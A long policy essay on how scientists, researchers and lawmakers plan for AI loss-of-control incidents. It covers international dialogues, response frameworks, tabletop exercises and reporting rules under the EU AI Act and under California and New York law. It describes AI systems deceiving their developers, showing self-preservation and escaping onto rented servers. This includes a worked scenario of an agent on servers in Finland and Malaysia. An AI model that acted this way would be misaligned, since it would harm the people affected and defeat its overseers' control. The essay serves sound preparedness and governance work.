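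The automated check could be the most useful thing in the text. An agent that ends up on a hospital network instead of a sealed test network is clearly outside its intended environment, so the check should stop it without anybody having to find out whose it is. But the company builds both the check and the seal, and a mistake in one may come with a mistake in the other. Somebody would still need the authority to order a shutdown if the check failed.

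In *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, Al-Sibai pointed out that there was "no word" on whether the proposed institutions would be inside an existing organisation such as the United Nations. The choice of host would affect nearly everything else about the body, including which countries belonged to it and who paid for it. A UN body would probably have to admit every member state, which might make governments reluctant to share sensitive details about their companies' models. A body made up only of countries with AI safety institutes would be small and quick, but it might leave out country B.

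### Shanghai and London

The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It focused on AI systems that deceive the people who are supposed to control them. Earlier statements had mostly treated such risks as future ones, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

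Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, lists three requests in its *Special Edition* (2025), which are safety assurance from developers, global red lines with compliance that others can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. The organisers' summary lists the same three and adds an international body to coordinate standards and verification for the red lines. Neither mentions incident reporting or a contingency plan. The international body from the Venice text therefore remained, but with a different job. The requests were less specific about emergencies than those in the Venice text, although the scientists now thought the danger was closer.

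Official links had grown, at least on the Chinese side. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists two signatories from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute that advises on policy and helps set technical standards. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reported that Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, signed the statement with more than 20 others. The scientists then presented it to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

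A separate event in Shanghai that month did address emergencies. Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, two groups at Tsinghua University and two from Oxford ran a workshop on "Early Warning and Crisis Coordination for Advanced AI". They held it under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule probably helped people from industry and international organisations speak freely, but it also means outsiders can't trace any particular idea back to the meeting.

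The Safe AI Forum and the AI Governance Initiative of Oxford's Martin School hosted the fifth IDAIS dialogue at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell among the signatories. The subject had changed again, to attacks carried out with the help of AI. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an announcement from the institute that Zhang founded, the signatories warned that non-state groups with limited technical ability could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. They called on countries to recognise the spread of AI cyberattacks and biological misuse as a shared threat and to work together to prevent harm.

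This is the most concrete forecast in the series, since it specifies the attacker, the means and the time. It covers only misuse, whereas the Venice text also covered loss of control. A government preparing for such attacks will need much of what it would need for a loss of control, such as contact points and ways to share technical evidence. But it may not prepare for a reputable company losing control of its own AI agent.

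### Was the vagueness a fault?

Al-Sibai also found the Venice statement "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might arise. This is a little unfair, because the statement refers readers to the Beijing red lines, which name particular dangers. The complaint is fairer when applied to the emergency proposals. The organisers had promised concrete proposals, but these don't describe what would happen on the day of an incident.

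The usual defence is that a statement by private individuals is meant to set an agenda. A group of professors cannot choose the host of an intergovernmental body or set its budget, and trying to do so would probably have lost them signatures. Concordia AI notes that the governance plan released at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2025 favours an approach centred on the United Nations. Signatories from other countries might well have objected to a text that endorsed this approach, and a text that ruled it out would have been awkward for some of the Chinese participants. The statement calls only for "an international body", which leaves governments to settle the UN's role.

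Gardels also argues that companies and security establishments have taken over the direction of AI, and that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside have the moral weight to correct this. For such scientists, broad agreement across political divides could matter more than detail. However, some of the signatories work for companies that build the models, so they are not disinterested. The argument is also better suited to a warning than to a plan. Governments may listen to a Nobel laureate who warns that AI is dangerous, but winning the prize doesn't show that he knows whether a reporting deadline should be 2 hours or 24.

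Some evidence suggests that the agenda-setting works, though most of it comes from people close to the dialogues. Zhang, one of the convenors, has said that many governments, including China's, have used the statements as a reference when writing policy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association was a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, and that it shows ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. Carnegie's president signed the Venice statement, so this view is not entirely independent either. The association, a coalition of Chinese institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, also falls some way short of what the Venice signatories wanted. An official from China's main economic planning agency has said that it has government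 support, but a coalition of research institutions is not an authority that can respond to an incident. Whether the dialogues contributed to the incident channel that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 is a separate question.

The defence works for the political details left blank, such as the host, the members and the budget, but is much weaker for the technical ones. The signatories included people who build and test advanced models. They could have suggested which logs a developer should keep, which signs should count as a tripwire and how long a company needs to stop a running system, without anyone having to choose between the United Nations and a smaller club. A similar group had been able to be specific in the Beijing statement, agreeing on five red lines in two days.

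Technical details go out of date. A capability threshold from 2024 could look far too low two years later, and the Venice signatories asked experts to update their list of recommended practices regularly. This is a good reason to leave out capability numbers, but a weaker reason to leave out reporting deadlines or the contents of a first message, which change slowly. The nuclear treaty's list of what to send after an accident dates from 1986 and was still suitable at Fukushima.

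A three-day meeting could not be expected to produce all of this. It is more disappointing that the group moved on to deception in 2025 and AI-enabled attacks in 2026 before filling in its emergency proposals. Chatham House's example of the HFC agreement suggests that a finished draft is valuable when political conditions change. A ministry that wanted to act on the Venice text would have to write nearly all of the emergency part itself. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported a more specific request in October 2026, when Hinton, Bengio and about 400 others asked for containment standards and a registry of significant security incidents.

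## Researchers' plans for responding to loss of control

The Venice signatories asked for contingency plans but left others to write them. Researchers have since drafted parts of such plans, mostly for use by a single government or by the companies that build AI. These drafts describe warning signs and developers' duties in some detail, but give much less detail on what one government would ask of another while an AI system was out of control.

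### RAND's three stages

Somani and colleagues published a report in July 2025 for RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments. They define loss of control as situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The definition excludes crashes of ordinary programs because those programs aren't autonomous.

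The study divides the response into three stages, and at each stage asks what is missing and who should supply it.

The first stage is detection. Researchers have found early signs of trouble in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves. But experts don't agree on which of these abilities could lead to loss of control, or which signs to watch for. Most checks take place before release, and developers do most of the monitoring afterwards, with little outside checking. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use, so passing a test gives limited reassurance. Open-source models are even harder to monitor, because people can modify them without telling anyone.

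Escalation means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it. The companies' published safety frameworks handle this differently, so if two firms saw the same behaviour, one might suspend its model while the other opened an internal inquiry.

At the third stage, containment and mitigation, people try to stop the AI system and limit the damage. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential but say they may not be enough. Containment may fail altogether if the system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

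They divide the work as follows:

| Stage | AI developers | Governments | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | More reliable tests, developed with researchers | Information sharing; tracking of computing resources | A common definition and criteria for detection, with governments leading |
| Escalation | Clear protocols and regular exercises | Possibly mandatory reporting; protected channels for whistleblowers | Coordination across sectors and borders |
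| Containment and mitigation | Fast, flexible containment measures | Better security for model weights | Research on containment; evidence that models are safe; a stronger safety culture |

Developers have the most urgent jobs, which are to raise the alarm and stop the system. Governments are asked only to consider making reports mandatory, so a company that kept quiet could delay everyone else's response unless one of its employees went to the authorities.

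The shared tasks are the most likely to go undone. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), an international list of research priorities published a year after the RAND study, still included loss-of-control risk assessment and incident response.

### Deciding that control has been lost

Several authors have tried to provide the missing threshold. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares existing definitions of loss of control and finds that they differ on basic points. A bill introduced by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal counts any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, this includes a shop's chatbot that offers a refund it was told not to offer, so an emergency plan based on this definition would be triggered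 every day. The Singapore definition of 2025 applies only if there is no clear path to regaining control. People may not know this until they have tried to regain it, so a plan based on this definition could be triggered too late.

Stix and colleagues then took 12 loss-of-control scenarios from the literature and plotted them by how severe they were and how hard they would be to stop. They arrived at three degrees:

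- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic damage that the US government uses to mark a national-level event.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Emergency plans matter most for bounded loss of control, which the literature also describes most often and most concretely. It is hard to recognise when a deviation is about to become something worse, and Stix and colleagues leave open both how to do this and what such a warning should trigger. They recommend "easy-to-enact emergency response plans" but do not set out what these should contain. Their practical advice is mostly about preventing loss of control by limiting where a system works, what it can reach and what it may do. For example, an agent that books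 business trips has no need to rent servers. Apollo Research followed this in June 2026 with a map of how using AI to do AI research could lead to loss of control.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, offers a scale of warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems already in use, or several research findings that point the same way. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence that a system is deliberately hiding what it does. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

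This is closer to something a duty officer could use, because a government could attach an instruction to each level, such as "call the developer" or "warn other countries". But the middle levels depend on the total number of incidents, which no single company would know, so somebody would have to collect reports from every company.

### Who acts in the first two days

In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Akash Wasil and his co-authors examined the American federal government. They wrote a plausible scenario for each of three threats and asked how officials would find out, what they could do and where they would fail.

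In the researchers' loss-of-control scenario, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own AI research tenfold. Safety staff ask for a pause, but managers refuse because they fear a less careful competitor will catch up. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact. If officials find out, the researchers want them, within 48 hours, to halt development of the system, secure its weights and bring together AI and national security experts. Over the following weeks and years, the government might nationalise such research and seek a verifiable agreement with China.

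The most useful part of the paper covers what happens between receiving a warning and acting on it. A junior official may not know where to send the report, and a senior one may drop the matter because they don't see why an AI that is good at research threatens national security. The remedies are cheap: a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise such cases, flowcharts, regular drills, and an up-to-date list of contacts at AI companies and the firms that supply their computing power.

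The other two scenarios concern stolen weights and weights that a company has published. For these, the paper focuses mostly on prevention, because nobody can take the weights back. It also acknowledges that the particular takeover it describes "seems quite unlikely" by itself. Part of the paper is out of date because it relied on reporting requirements in an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

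Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research goes further on reporting requirements in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Before releasing an advanced system, a company would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable danger. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, if a company had claimed that its model can't help an amateur break into computer systems, and an amateur used it to do so, the company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of finding out, even if the amateur did no damage.

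This avoids the argument over definitions, because the company's own claims provide the trigger. The agency could coordinate containment, examine the model and require other developers to fix the same weakness. However, a company could protect itself by making vague claims that are hard to weaken, so the agency would need the power to reject a poor case. The proposal also covers only publicly released systems, so it would not apply to an agent that escaped during a company's internal tests, although Ortega notes that the same method could in principle cover internal use.

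Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, covers how to respond to an incident and leaves detection aside. He separates accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, from cases in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, he wants automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. For a hostile system, he wants officials to authorise stronger measures step by step, because the system may adapt to whatever they do. He insists that responders remove the threat before lifting any restrictions, since a dormant copy could restart the incident.

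### An agent on rented servers in two countries

Suppose a hosting company in Finland discovers that a customer paid for a server with a stolen card. Its staff find an AI agent running on the server with nobody in charge of it, and the logs contain a reference to a second rented server in Malaysia. The agent came from an American developer, which has not noticed that a copy is missing. The agent has done no visible damage so far.

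At the detection stage, the Finnish company would probably treat the case as card fraud, cancel the account and perhaps tell the police. That would leave the Malaysian copy running and might destroy the evidence. If governments and developers had agreed on criteria for detection, as Somani and colleagues recommend, the staff could recognise an unattended agent renting its own server as a warning sign and would then call Finland's cybersecurity authorities. Tracking computing resources would probably not have helped earlier, because two rented servers provide very little computing power.

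If Finnish officials had to find the developer of an AI system during a loss of control, it wouldn't be obvious which American office to call. Wasil and colleagues list several existing lines that could take reports of AI emergencies, at the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. In practice, the Finns would call their usual American contact on hacking, who may never have dealt with a loss of control.

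Escalation begins when the United States contacts the developer. The engineer on duty should call the head of security, who should call an executive with the authority to suspend the model. Somani and colleagues want companies to rehearse these calls. If the executive wants to wait for legal advice, an employee could use a protected channel to tell the government how serious the problem is.

Officials also have to decide whether this is an emergency. Under Stix and colleagues' definitions, it is still a deviation if it proves easy to contain. On the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, one isolated case would be Level 2, but proof that the agent had been hiding would point to Level 4. Finnish and American officials could easily disagree, and the Malaysian government will not hear about the agent unless one of them calls. Somani and colleagues assign international coordination jointly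 to developers, AI safety institutes and government departments, so each might expect another to make the call.

Containment is harder because the developer doesn't own the servers. It can cancel any of its own passwords that the agent holds, but only the hosting companies or local authorities can switch the machines off. The Malaysian host might reasonably refuse a request from a California developer it doesn't know. It would want a request from its own government, which would want some evidence.

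If Finland acts an hour before Malaysia, the second copy has an hour to react, so the three governments need to agree on a time to act, and somebody has to save the logs before then. Afterwards, if the governments follow Gruetzemacher's advice, they will keep the restrictions in place while they look for other copies, which could mean calling hosting companies in countries that have not yet been alerted.

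During mitigation, the developer has to find out how the agent escaped and tell other companies. If Ortega's proposal were extended to internal tests, an American agency could order American developers to close the same security gap, but it would have no such authority over developers in Paris or Beijing.

Even this easy case requires at least five calls among six organisations: the developer, two hosting companies and three national authorities. Two of the calls cross a border. The plans are most specific about calls within the developer's own company and country.

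### Last resorts

Some researchers have asked what governments could do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world. Vermeer, a RAND researcher, assessed the main technical options in 2025: turning other AI systems against the rogue AI, shutting down networks, and disabling electronic equipment on a large scale. He concluded that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against such an AI, and that the measures could themselves get out of control or have unintended effects.

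Gruetzemacher is somewhat more willing to plan for such measures. At his highest level of severity, governments would shut down power and other critical infrastructure, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. He acknowledges that losing power could threaten billions of people's means of survival. He therefore wants countries to invest beforehand in food supplies, medicines and backup power, partly because leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown that their populations can survive.

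A government seems very unlikely to order such a shutdown in time. Its leaders would need to be almost certain that the threat was real, and his framework doesn't address how they would verify that. Investing in food reserves and backup power would still be worthwhile, because both are also useful in a war or a severe storm.

### What happens when people rehearse

A few groups have tested parts of these plans in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two that the institute ran in April and June 2025, about a loss of control at a leading AI company. The exercises showed that methods of monitoring and response were well behind what current and near-future models could do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND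 exercise in which participants acted as the American president's senior security advisers and responded to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about governments outside the United States. RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, developed three sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model backed by the ministers' own government, to carry out cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and published its weights, so the ministers had no company they could usefully pressure.

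Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of dealing with it. They had no independent way to judge the model, so they relied on what the developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. The 2025 RAND recommendations don't mention this last problem, which could be serious in any country with one favoured AI firm.

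The scenario concerned misuse by criminals, so it did not directly test plans for loss of control. But if the model were acting by itself, ministers would face the same questions about thresholds and information, without the option of arresting criminals.

### Is it too late by then?

The most serious objection to these plans is that a response may no longer work by the time anyone detects the problem. A capable system could copy itself widely or gain control of important resources before people noticed. The planners largely accept this for the worst cases. Wasil and colleagues say the best time to intervene is before the AI system's abilities start to grow explosively. Gruetzemacher expects some incidents to develop faster than people can make decisions. For those in which regaining control is impossible, he proposes investing to make them less likely but offers no response plan.

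One reply is that many cases will be less extreme. An agent on two rented servers, for example, can be stopped if the right people talk to each other. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face said it had detected and contained an autonomous agent inside its systems. Another reply is that a plan can take effect before control is lost, for instance when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. A third is that automatic measures don't have to wait for a meeting.

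The objection is probably right about a very capable AI system that has already spread, and Vermeer's findings support it. But it is a poor reason to have no plan for the period before that. If anything, it supports early triggers and spending more on detection than on dramatic countermeasures. Gruetzemacher maintains that response should still work when detection works poorly, but responders can't switch off a server they haven't found, and he admits that some incidents may be extremely hard to detect in time.

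### Does planning encourage racing?

Another worry is that emergency plans will make companies and governments more reckless. A company might argue that it can safely release a more powerful model because the authorities are ready for an accident. Similarly, dams encourage people to build on flood plains.

Some arguments for preparedness do little to calm this worry, because they imply that governments won't have to slow down. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that risk assessment and preparedness are still needed under the Trump administration, which prefers innovation to regulation. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national strategy. Wasil and colleagues also count it as an advantage that governments can prepare without affecting innovation. These are good ways to persuade a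 government that wants to move fast.

On the other hand, companies and governments were already racing without such plans, so refusing to write them would probably not stop anyone. Several of the planners also put prevention first. Vermeer calls it paramount because the last resorts are so poor, and Stix and colleagues would rather keep highly advanced systems out of dangerous settings than manage the consequences. A plan can also encourage prevention if it covers more than cleanup. The first step that Wasil and colleagues recommend is to halt development, and a company that knows a stated warning sign will stop its work has a reason to avoid triggering it.

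### Is the danger too speculative?

Loss of control on a catastrophic scale has never happened, but Wasil and colleagues argue that a threat need only be plausible to justify preparation. In reply to some people who think such planning wastes effort, they point out that governments prepare for terrorist attacks and pandemics without knowing when they will come or what form they will take. They also list the assumptions behind their scenarios, including that AI abilities could improve faster than methods of control.

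Stix and colleagues go further, arguing that competition will lead people to give AI systems more access and more permissions over time. They argue that even if developers learned to align every system with human intentions, ordinary malfunctions would eventually cause something to go wrong. This is a persuasive argument that accidents will happen, but it is little help in predicting how soon they will come or how bad they will be. Stix and colleagues deliberately don't estimate the probabilities.

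A contact list and a yearly exercise cost very little and would also be useful in an ordinary cyberattack. The case for giving officials the power to shut down a national network depends much more on how likely a catastrophic loss of control is.

### The missing foreign ministry

Most of these plans include little about other countries. Ortega's proposal covers only the United States. Wasil and colleagues devote one paragraph to the subject, recommending Track II dialogues, red lines and infrastructure for passing on urgent warnings quickly. Gruetzemacher warns that a system that has entrenched itself around the world will require governments either to coordinate or to violate each other's sovereignty. He lists a coordinated international response among his measures but does not discuss the geopolitics.

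Part of the reason is probably that the researchers were writing for a particular government, which can change its own procedures without asking anyone. Secrecy is another obstacle, as in the hospital case, and the country that most needs a warning might be a rival. The officials in the European exercises also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They wanted international arrangements that could start quickly, because negotiations during the simulated crisis were too slow. Vermeer likewise recommends coordinating before a crisis, since a country that acts alone at short notice takes a large risk and will probably achieve too little.

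*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* raises the more basic question of who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency. Chatham House's idea of protocols that existing organisations could use without a new treaty would avoid some of the negotiation, but a government would still need to tell an organisation about the incident.

Governments could start with less than that. In the Finnish case, the officials in Helsinki need the phone number of someone in Kuala Lumpur who can have a particular server switched off at an agreed time, and both sides need to have settled beforehand how much evidence that person will ask for. Finland and Malaysia can do this without sharing a definition of loss of control.

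## Incident-reporting laws in the European Union and the United States

Governments depend on companies for news of AI incidents, so the European Union and California now require some AI developers to report serious ones. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Unlike the scientists' statements, these laws set deadlines, name a recipient for the reports and provide for fines. But legislators wrote them mainly to inform their own officials, which becomes a problem when an incident crosses a border.

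### Two duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, treats AI models and finished products separately. Article 55 applies to companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as ranking emergency patients or choosing among job applicants.

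If an AI agent escapes from its developer and does damage, Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies. If triage software in a Lyon hospital puts a heart-attack patient at the back of the queue, Article 73 requires the software's supplier to report it, even if the supplier pays another company for the underlying model.

Both duties use the same definition of a "serious incident". The European Commission (2025) quotes it in draft guidance on Article 73. An incident or malfunction counts if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

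- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" covers software that misleads a doctor who then harms a patient. Near misses fall outside the definition, as they do under the OECD's terms. Read strictly, the definition also excludes an escaped agent that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

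### How fast a model's developer must report

Under Article 55, a provider must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act sets no deadline in days. Specific deadlines come from a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the law. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

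The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code sets these limits for a first report:

- **Two days** if the model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** if it led to a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, or if somebody stole its weights or the model copied them out itself.
- **Ten days** if it led to a death.
- **Fifteen days** if it led to serious harm to health, property or the environment, or to a breach of fundamental-rights rules.

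The five-day category goes further than the Act's own definition, because it covers the theft of a model's weights even if nobody has been harmed yet. A company has longer to report a death than a break-in, probably because an intruder can keep spreading while the company writes its report.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example is in Belgium and the agent's developer is in California. The hospital's systems fail at four on Monday morning. On Thursday the developer reads its logs and realises that its agent was responsible, which starts the reporting period. If it never read the logs, the period would never start. If the hospital can restore its records from backups, the disruption is probably not "irreversible", so the five-day limit applies and the report is due the following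 Tuesday, eight days after the break-in.

The code is meant to reduce the second risk. Companies that sign it agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and business customers how to report problems. But a news story about a failed hospital computer will not help much if it doesn't mention AI.

The first report must cover seven points, as far as the company knows them: the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and its recommendations to the authorities. The analysis of causes can come later. If the incident continues, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must also keep its records for at least five years.

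This list is the closest equivalent in AI law to the nuclear treaty's list of what to send after an accident. The request for recommendations is particularly useful, since the developer may be the only party that knows how to stop its model. But the list is more useful to a regulator reconstructing events than to a victim still dealing with an intruder. It does not specifically include the network addresses or stolen passwords that the Belgian hospital's engineers would need on the first day.

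### High-risk products

Providers of high-risk AI systems have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if somebody has died, and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several EU countries. These are maximums, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, which gives the text of the Act as amended up to July 2026. The provider must report immediately once it has established that its system probably caused the incident, but it may send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

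The report goes to the market surveillance authority, which enforces product safety rules, in the country where the incident happened. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. The provider must investigate, but it has to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could compromise later inquiries. A similar rule would also help preserve the logs after a loss of control.

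The *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a package of amendments postponed the duties for high-risk products to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 will probably matter little before then. The Commission was due to issue guidance on the article by 2 August 2025 but had only a draft that September. The draft expressly excludes general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it does not help a developer whose agent has escaped.

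### What the Commission may order

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from a provider, and if the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

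The power to take a model off the market has limits in an emergency. If the Commission withdrew the Californian developer's model, businesses in Europe would lose access to it, but the copy inside the Belgian hospital would keep running. A recall also wouldn't cover a more powerful model that a company was testing but had never put on the European market, and it couldn't retrieve published weights. Arab48 notes that releasing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt its developer from the systemic-risk duties, so the developer would still have to report incidents that it could no longer stop.

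The Commission also needs people who can judge what a company tells it. *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German report from etailment on the enforcement drive, says the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on the companies' claims. It can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. But the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that the AI Office had too few technical staff. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also observed that nobody there had the job of following the newest developments in AI, because the staff constantly had urgent deadlines. An office in that position would struggle to decide within a day whether to restrict a model that millions of people use.

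### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the companies.

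According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests. One, sent to developers of advanced models, covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other, about transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 says the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety and security, which seems to merge the two sets. The difference matters when judging how much of this enforcement concerns emergencies, because late copyright paperwork doesn't mean a company has lost control of its agents.

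The summer's break-ins by AI agents prompted some of the safety questions, but Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins. One reason for doubt is that Article 2 excludes research, testing and development carried out before a model reaches the market, although the code covers a model's entire life, including its development. Another complication is that developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

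The requests do not mean that any company broke the law. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and on 2 December Mätzler was still drawing lessons from the August requests. This pace is normal for a regulator checking compliance, but it would be much too slow for a hospital that needed the answers to get its laboratory working again.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. This is ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

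The law requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

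A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than a billion dollars' worth of property. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many incidents. If the agent in the Belgian hospital locks the staff out of their records but nobody is hurt, its Californian developer probably has nothing to report. The same is probably true if a thief copies a model's weights but hasn't yet used them. Only the fourth kind of incident requires no harm, but it does require deception, and an agent that gets out of a badly sealed test hasn't necessarily deceived anybody. The excluded cases include those in which an early warning would be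 most useful, though lawmakers may have wanted to spare the state a flood of minor reports.

Another part of SB 53, which protects employees who raise concerns, defines the same term more broadly, to include thefts of weights that lead only to property damage. This definition helps determine which employees are protected but doesn't extend the company's duty to report, so a safety engineer might be protected for raising a theft that her employer need not report.

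A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. In the Belgian case, if the delayed laboratory results injured a patient and the developer learned of this on the same Thursday, its report would be due on a Friday more than two weeks after the break-in.

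The Office of Emergency Services is a sensible recipient because it also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires and is used to taking urgent calls. But SB 53 gives it little to do with a report except review it. The reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. SB 53 does not let the office order a developer to suspend a model or hand over its logs. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary without naming companies.

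Under California's SB 53, only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which may reach $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

### New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), she signed it a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. The final version dates from March 2026. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, checked in late October 2026, still listed 1 January 2027 as the starting date.

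The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text, copies California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, along with its thresholds for computing power and revenue. An agent that breaks into a hospital without hurting anyone is therefore likely to fall outside this law too.

New York's deadline is much shorter once an incident qualifies. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422*, a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. The second condition prevents a company from gaining time by delaying its decision. In the Belgian case with an injured patient, the report would be due on Sunday. As in California, an imminent risk to life shortens the limit to 24 hours and allows the company to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law firm Wiley,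 in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), interprets this as an additional duty, so a company that has called the police must still report to the state within 72 hours.

California and New York let companies amend their reports, and the EU's rules provide for incomplete ones. The usual argument for longer deadlines, that an early report may be wrong, is therefore not very persuasive here.

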